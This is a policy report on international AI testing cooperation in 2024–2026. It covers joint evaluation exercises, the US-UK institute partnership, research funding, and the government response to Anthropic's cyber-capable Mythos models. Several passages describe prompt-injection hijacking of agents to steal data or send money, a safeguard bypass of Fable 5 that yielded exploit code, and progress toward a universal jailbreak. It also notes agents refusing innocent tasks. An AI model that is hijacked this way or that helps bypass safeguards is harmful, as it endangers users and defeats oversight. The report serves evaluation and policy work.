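In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. A press release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

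Politics probably mattered too. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the Trump administration had dropped "Safety" from the American center's name that June. All ten members can support measurement, whatever they think of AI regulation. But the new name also describes a narrower job. The founding mission statement was about understanding "AI safety risks and mitigations", while the network now concentrates on how to evaluate models. All three known joint exercises took place before the renaming, and the network's main publications since then have been advice on testing.

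### Is the United States still an active member?

The United States is involved in the network's joint testing of AI models, but more as a source of methods than as a tester. The second and third joint exercises, in February and July 2025, each had nine participants, and the United States was the only member missing. American officials did attend the network's meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the American center hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

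The administration has since explained what it wants from membership. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published in February, the center takes credit for founding the network and says its aim is technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promises to keep advocating for US interests in the network. This fits the center's broader assignment to oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

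The network met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), lists the United States as a member but doesn't identify which members attended. The United States was therefore still in the network that summer, and its methods were still influential, since the guide that members completed for the meeting draws heavily on a NIST draft. There is less evidence that American staff are still running tests with the whole group.

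### One model, three sets of scores

The first exercise was a trial run before the San Francisco launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used old public benchmarks on which good models already scored near the maximum, because they wanted to see whether all three institutes would get the same results.

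One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of math word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but the model scored 6.5 percentage points lower in Singapore's test.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems, correct answers | 96.4% | 94.8% | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% |
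| Reading test, F1 score | 82.7% | 73.3% | 77.5% |

To find the cause, the institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the right answer is 18, a model that reasons correctly but reaches the length limit before writing "18" gets no credit, and neither does one that writes "eighteen dollars" when the software accepts only digits. Singapore's corrected score implies that problems with the test, rather than the model, accounted for about six in ten of the answers it had originally marked wrong.

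The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong in the answer) with recall (the share of the answer's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "1912" and the model replies "in April 1912", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/3, so the F1 score is 0.5. A prompt that gets shorter answers from the model can therefore raise its score without making it better at reading.

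The institutes wrote different prompts on purpose. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore added four examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American score was almost 10 points above the British one.

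Debugging would not remove this difference, because each score is correct for the instructions the model was given. The gap is also large for AI testing. In the American cyber test, OpenAI's o1 beat its best competitor by 10 points. If one government had tested o1 and another had tested the competitor, a difference in prompts might have produced a lead of that size or hidden it.

The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers wrote the worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

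### Ten languages and two models

Singapore led the second exercise, in which the members tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

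The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaks. Members translated over 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them, and people who knew each language judged the responses. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The results don't show which model got which score. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

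A language model also graded the responses. It was least reliable in Japanese and Telugu, languages for which a government might most want to save on human graders. Its verdicts differed from those of human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, usually because it passed a response because of an opening warning, even though the response then gave the harmful information.

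Some differences between countries are legal or cultural, and better software can't remove them. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese responses, pointed out that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi responses tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite, making refusals harder to count.

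### Agents that leak, pay and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents and had two parts. In the first, again led by Singapore, participants gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others tested whether an agent could be hijacked by an instruction, hidden in a file or website, to steal data or send money. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting the tweets in a file when one of them contains a password.

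The better agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. These rates were far lower than in the exercise with chatbots, but a failure didn't always mean the agent had done something dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some cases, couldn't get its tools to work. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable agent could score higher without being any more careful.

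Models used as graders did worse than before, disagreeing with human graders about a quarter of the time. The humans also had trouble, and debated, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably give different answers.

In the second part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag problems. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score:

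- Success depended most on the choice of benchmark. Both models found Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level problems, much harder than the 79 problems in InterCode.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.
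- Repeating each problem five times made the scores steadier, but going from five to ten added little.

Repeating each test matters because chance strongly affects the results. On about half of the InterCode problems, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a laboratory that ran each problem once could get a noticeably different score from another that did the same. Technical faults also matter. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the problems they failed.

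The United States didn't take part, but the testers used its center's version of Cybench and the accompanying agents. Sharing code is an easy and useful form of cooperation because it removes one source of disagreement between laboratories.

### When can governments compare their results?

*Best Practice* (2026), the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators always to use the same scoring rules when comparing models. The choice of prompts and settings is harder because it depends on what a government wants to learn. It should keep the prompt the same to compare how two models respond to it, but may have to tune the prompt for each model to find the most each can do, as the Americans did with Llama, because results from a poor prompt reveal little about a model's limits.

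Two governments therefore need to agree on the question before they compare scores. They also need to publish enough detail for others to find errors. The guide recommends recording every change to a prompt and its effect on the score, and checking automatic graders against human judgment on a sample.

Tests of the most dangerous AI capabilities can't be fully open, because published questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. In a post listed by UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible about methods while keeping such material private. Close allies can exchange these private tests with each other.

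The guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to testing agents, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Officials most need comparable evidence on these subjects. The members plan to work on agents next.

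### The American and British institutes

The American and British institutes became partners before the network existed. On April 1, 2024, the two governments signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding under which their institutes would align their scientific methods, run at least one joint test of a publicly available model and explore exchanging staff.

By late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) were testing models before release. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, which they could access for a limited period before its release on December 5. The o1 tests covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

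In their joint testing, the two teams did at least some of the work separately, each using its own methods, and the report gives the British software tests separate chapters. If two teams with different tools reach the same conclusion about a model, a flaw in one team's setup is less likely to explain it. The teams can also divide the work, which matters when a company allows them only a short time with a model.

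American and British testers also developed the agent hijacking attacks that the American center published in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Their cooperation continued under the new administration, even though the United States stayed out of the network's later exercises. Later in 2025, both institutes tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

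### A technology deal held up by a tax

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a broader memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. They promised more work by the institutes on measurement and standards, on understanding the most advanced models, and on exchanging staff. Most of the memorandum covered other subjects, including nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, and exports of AI models and data centers. The £31 billion announced alongside it was company investment, mostly in AI infrastructure, not government research funding.

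The United States suspended the deal in December 2025 because of trade disputes. Talks resumed by February 2026, but the deal was still only partly revived in late October, as Kirkwood reported in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). The governments still disagreed over Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies. In August, after the administration threatened 100 percent tariffs, Britain signaled that it might reconsider the tax, as Ventura reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).

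The dispute doesn't seem to have stopped the testing. The institutes examined Kimi K3 while the deal was unresolved, and they had worked together for more than a year before the deal existed. The dispute may have disrupted staff exchanges and joint standards more, since they need longer commitments from both governments.

Defense cooperation has moved ahead separately. In September 2026, Britain's defense ministry and the Pentagon's chief AI office announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, including the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partners want "trusted" systems that work together at sea and in the air. This will require some reliability testing, but the partnership's main purpose is to deploy military AI.

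### Who pays for shared research?

Governments can cooperate on research in three ways. With pooled funding, several funders support projects through one program. With parallel funding, they agree on a subject and each pays for its own projects. They can also share methods, such as a test or a guide, without funding research jointly.

When the network launched, NIST reported parallel funding commitments totaling "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of synthetic content (text, images, sound and video made by AI). The research was to include ways to label such content and to prevent models from producing sexual images of children.

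| Funder | Commitment in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million for FY2025 |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia's national science agency | About $1.4 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These sums total about $11.3 million counting one year of South Korea's pledge, or $16.7 million counting all four. Private funders account for $4.25 million. The money was for a narrow part of AI safety research, and none of it was specifically for testing whether models can help build weapons.

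The American share is the least certain. USAID planned to provide the $3.8 million from its FY2025 funds, but Congress had not appropriated the money for this research. The money was also meant for training and for using AI responsibly in developing countries, so only part of it would have gone to research on synthetic content. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid two months later and shut USAID down as an independent agency in July 2025, so much of the money may never have been paid out.

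The best example of pooled funding is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers from several fields, including computer science, game theory and cryptography, could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and some could also get free computing power. The first funders included British research agencies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business.

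In February 2026, Britain announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the program and that total funding had reached £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It said the first grants would support about 60 projects in eight countries. The funding isn't fully pooled, since Amazon's contribution is largely computing power that researchers can use only on Amazon's services. Still, researchers can submit one application to a program backed by two governments and several private funders.

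No US government agency was among the funders announced by then. The project has plenty of American funding from companies and a foundation. Canada's participation shows that a government can join without a treaty or a large budget, so the absence of an American agency looks more like a choice than the result of a legal obstacle.

The joint tests don't require a common fund. CAISI and UK AISI each pay for their own staff and computing, and they exchange results and code. A budget cut in either country would therefore weaken the joint work, as it would for the Five Eyes cyber agencies.

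The administration is willing to discuss international science funding when it concerns the use of AI. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, endorsed an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, widen researchers' access to computing power and try new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The initiative's stated goal is faster science, though some of the computing power could eventually help people who study AI safety.

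## How well did research, testing and allied cyber defense work together in 2026?

Testing of AI models worked better than communication between the testers and the people who needed the results. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and British evaluators published detailed results that month. But the American agency that defends civilian networks waited about two months for full access to the model. In June, the US government cut off foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two newer models. Most of the public evidence came from companies and Britain, and apparently none came from research funded by NSF, DARPA or IARPA.

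### What the tests showed in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, the company gave a group of big technology and cybersecurity firms access so they could strengthen their defenses (Nolan, 2026). This program, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners. Anthropic also briefed the American and British governments, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

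The best public test results are in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

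The results of only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even 7 percent might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A more important limitation is that nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The test therefore showed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly protected network once it had access, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one.

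The model failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure reveals little about how it would do against a power plant's controls. The scores may also understate its abilities, since it was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit.

UK AISI had trouble keeping its forecasts current. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed every simulation the institute had.

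The British government paid for these tests, and the results were published, so even allies without a testing center could read them. CAISI, NIST's testing center, was reportedly testing Mythos too, but its public list of recent evaluations includes only Chinese models.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by June 2. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser, Scientific American reported. Months before Mythos, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had shown that AI systems could find and repair real flaws without human help. Its teams had found 83 by March 2026, but comparing that total with Glasswing's isn't fair because Glasswing's partners were large companies searching their own code with a newer model.

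### CISA's two-month wait

Officials in Washington reacted quickly but without much of a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* dates the meeting to the day of the announcement. Within days, the White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies. IFP took this as a sign that the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings.

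Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the announcement. The NSA was already using it, although its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but without access, CISA's staff couldn't use it to search for flaws in government software or learn firsthand what to tell power companies and banks.

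The reason for the delay is unclear. CISA was short of staff, and its acting director told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like", but Axios could not establish whether these shortages had slowed its request.

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. Other federal technology officials had privately complained that the office hadn't properly briefed them on using it to look for vulnerabilities.

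It was also unclear who was in charge. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes how the White House prepared an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but President Trump pulled it hours before the signing ceremony. Bessent had pushed for action, reportedly because he thought National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was moving too slowly. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly argued against the order, saying that companies were already sharing models voluntarily and that it might slow American companies in their race with China. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew beforehand that the president would postpone it.

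Frazier traces part of the problem to the law that created the director's office. The law gives the director few powers of his own, so his influence depends on his standing with the president. When the Treasury Secretary has more influence, an allied official who follows the organization chart may contact the wrong person.

### A June order with no role for allies

On June 2, President Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those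 partners.

The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order rules out mandatory licensing and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws, check each other's findings and decide which patches are most urgent.

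The order has no provisions for allied governments. A British or Japanese agency could perhaps become a trusted partner, but neither has any right to early access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. Under the American order, a model's status depends on a classified threshold. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the tests, but it keeps allies from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

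The order provided no new money. It directed the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programs had funds for developing AI that detects software flaws.

A companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to linking safety research with alliances. It directs the national security agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also directs the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI and for sharing American intelligence findings with them "as appropriate". Most tasks in the memorandum have a deadline of 90 or 120 days, but this strategy has no deadline. The strategy also covers only foreign AI, so American agencies could comply fully without telling allies anything they had learned about Mythos.

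Anthropic moved faster, announcing on the day of the order that about 150 more organizations would join Glasswing. The expanded program reached more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Access for many foreign organizations therefore depended on Anthropic's selection process rather than on their governments' ties with Washington.

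### The export controls of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban explicitly included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone.

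The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the controls denied allies a capability that anyone could already get elsewhere.

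The government and Anthropic lacked a common way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. A trick that gets a model to do one harmless but forbidden task is very different from a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous tasks. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. Much federally funded AI safety research aims to measure AI risks, but the companies had to write this scale themselves, after the controls had taken effect.

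British testers also had relevant evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. But around the time of the launch, the head of UK AISI's red team said the institute had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. The two accounts are compatible, because the institute could have made progress without finding a universal jailbreak. If the British team was right, its findings could have been more serious than Amazon's. It isn't publicly known whether American officials consulted the British testers before acting.

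They apparently didn't consult widely in Washington either. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had no interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The controls also affected American defenders. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, Defense One reported, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. An American official said the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had been authorized to use Mythos through Project Glasswing and could no longer do so.

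The immediate loss to allied governments was probably small, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to only a few partners, the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and the directive didn't affect older models such as Mythos Preview. Private users had more trouble. Legion, a legal technology company, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK.

Anthropic got the controls lifted on June 30 after training a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Federally funded testing clearly informed a security decision here, though it would have been more useful before the shutdown. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

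Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages. The government approved access for a set of American organizations on June 26, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners on June 30. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

RUSI expected the episode to strengthen European demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning models that no foreign government can switch off. A group of British companies, including the defense contractor BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a British frontier model. Such projects are expensive and may not produce models that match American ones, but the June shutdown gave their supporters an example of the risk of relying on foreign models.

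### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint warning on June 22, during the shutdown and 76 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has six signatories, including the NSA's cybersecurity director and CISA's acting director. Along with their prediction that frontier models would transform attack and defense within months, they advised organizations to do five things:

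- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install security updates faster
- replace or isolate software that no longer gets updates
- restrict who can reach critical systems
- rehearse what to do after a break-in

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* also noted that the advice had hardly changed in decades and that the statement cited no secret sources. The agencies didn't cite public tests either, not even UK AISI's. Citing them would have made the warning more persuasive, because a bank's board might reasonably ask what had changed since last year, and the 32-step simulation was a good answer.

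Mythos Preview did best against weakly protected networks, so the agencies' old advice to update faster and tighten access should still make its attacks harder. But the agencies also urged organizations to use AI for defense while the American government was barring Canadians, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders from one of the best models for the purpose. Agency staff could cooperate on a warning, but they had no control over the ban, which was the decision that mattered most to allied defenders that month.

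Some allies had found other ways to learn about the new models. New Zealand's center was working with companies that had tested them, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. That helps a small agency that can't afford to run large tests, although companies have their own reasons for stressing some risks over others.

### Access after the controls

The government's influence over releases extended beyond the export controls. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). As the title suggests, Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice, even though the June order ruled one out. It is unclear whether any allied agency was among the model's first users.

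On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organizations got access, and that no company had withheld a major model from the British institute in this way before. TNW reported that British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision, and there is no public evidence that the US government asked for it.

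OpenAI still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, a British government spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 could therefore be an exception. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals and thought Britain could base its AI strategy on UK AISI for at most two more years. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

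Brundage's point also matters to the United States, because the US government had relied on British testers for some of the best public evidence about American models without paying for it. If UK AISI loses early access, CAISI would have to do more of that work itself or go without a second opinion.

### The PHP flaws in October

In October, defenders faced the kind of emergency the Five Eyes had warned about. PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, received emergency fixes on October 21 for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

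Word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes, so the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. Defenders with commercial AI had apparently found the flaws first, though only just in time.

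It is unclear whether the Five Eyes agencies responded jointly, so the episode can't show how fast they coordinate in an emergency. A joint warning would have helped website owners only if it came within hours or days. The agencies' June statement took 11 weeks, but they weren't responding to a specific flaw and had no comparable deadline. It is also unclear how much the Treasury's clearinghouse contributed, although its purpose is to find flaws and get patches out.

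### Which links worked

Testing led to advice most directly inside the British government. By the time UK AISI published its Mythos results, it had written a post with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders should prepare for frontier AI. The two organizations have different jobs, but the same government funds both. AISI ended its technical report by referring readers to the center's advice on basic protections.

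The American equivalent would be a direct link from CAISI to CISA. That link was weak in April, when CAISI was reportedly testing a model that CISA couldn't use. The June order gives CISA a role in developing the new classified tests but reduces NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to a consulting role. This may bring testing and defense closer together, but it could also leave the government's most experienced civilian testers with little involvement.

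Governments generally cooperated faster with companies than with each other. Cooperation with companies was also less dependable, because Anthropic could withhold a model from Britain without explanation, and the Commerce Department could cut off every ally with one letter. The older testing partnership between CAISI and UK AISI survived the June dispute, and the two institutes assessed China's Kimi K3 together in July. But neither institute controls access to American models, so their good working relationship couldn't protect the British institute's access.

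The link between federally funded research and allied defense is the hardest to find. None of the known emergency measures in 2026 came from an NSF grant or an IARPA program, though basic research often takes years to become useful, and one year is a short period to judge it by. The AI Cyber Challenge, which was designed to produce practical tools, is the most likely to have contributed directly, but there is no public evidence that allied agencies used its finalists' systems in 2026.

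Much of the rest is secret. In June, according to Defense One, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defense editor later reported that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorized test of internal networks. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, or whether the NSA shared its results with its Five Eyes partners. It may well have, since the partnership was created to share secrets.

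The classified tests will make such questions harder to answer. Around the same time, CAISI was reportedly under orders to stop publishing its findings, which prompted a letter of concern from Senator Budd's office (2026). Allies with high-level security clearances may learn at least as much as before. Countries outside the Five Eyes, and the hospitals and power companies that have to install the patches, depend much more on what the testers publish.

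## Is the funding large enough, and who should control it?

CAISI's budget, at most $10 million for FY2026, is too small for the tasks the administration has given it. President Trump's science adviser, OpenAI, and senior members of both parties on the House Science Committee all want a stronger center, so the funding debate is mostly about how much to spend. People disagree more about who should control the center. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing much of its work, and its officials now report informally to the White House.

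### What would $84 million buy?

IFP has made the most detailed case for more money. Its researchers listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given the center and estimated the staff each would need. They put the cost at $26 million a year for a limited center and $84 million for one equipped to do everything on the list.

The table shows the yearly cost of the equipped center. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other four from $84 million.

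| Work | Cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing expertise into government | $3.5 million | Hiring leading researchers, joint research with DARPA |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for weapons risks and backdoors, standards for secure data centers |
| Running evaluations and following AI progress | $13.7 million | Testing American and foreign models, studying how other countries use AI |
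| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | Briefings, international standards meetings, warnings about attacks |
| Everything else | About $32 million | Support staff, overhead, contractors, computing |

Most of the money is for people. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which comes to about $350,000 a year per employee. At that rate, the $52 million in the first four rows would pay for about 150 people.

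IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and 10 percent for other overhead. It adds 10 percent of that subtotal for contractors and grants and 8 percent for computing. Applied to $52 million, these rules give $74 million to $79 million, so the $84 million includes either a small margin or something the rules don't cover.

The eight percent for computing comes to between $5 million and $6 million a year, which looks low for testing every important American and foreign model. UK AISI reached its computing limit in the spring while Mythos Preview was still getting further in simulated attacks.

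IFP also expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work, but the center's own results make this doubtful. When CAISI, as the center was then called, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it used three mathematics tests based on competitions from 2024 and 2025. All five models in the comparison scored at least 95 percent on all three, so those tests can no longer show which model is better, and somebody has to write harder ones.

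Other assumptions may be too generous. IFP applies the same salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators but understates the cost of senior researchers. The $84 million is best read as a sign that the center needs several times its current budget.

The limited center would have about a third of the equipped center's staff. It could run its most important tests but would have almost no part in a planned network where banks and utilities would report attacks that use AI. These reports would help others patch the same flaws in time. Such a network would have been useful in 2026, when CISA had to wait two months for full access to Mythos Preview.

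IFP suggests several ways to pay for the center's growth without a new law. NIST could move money from its other research, since its leaders have discretion over about 70 percent of the account that funds its laboratories, but funding an equipped center this way would mean cutting other measurement work. The center could also draw on a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, or sell evaluations to other agencies.

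Congress could also pass the EPIC Act, which would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could take money from companies and philanthropists for things like fellowships and partnerships. IFP still wants appropriations to pay for the center's core work. A center that relied on AI companies' donations to test their models would have a reason to be lenient.

### The comparison with Britain

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would make the British budget about $80 million. That is about five times the US figure if the temporary loan that IFP counts is included, bringing the US total to $15 million. It would be three times the $27 million in the FY2027 budget request.

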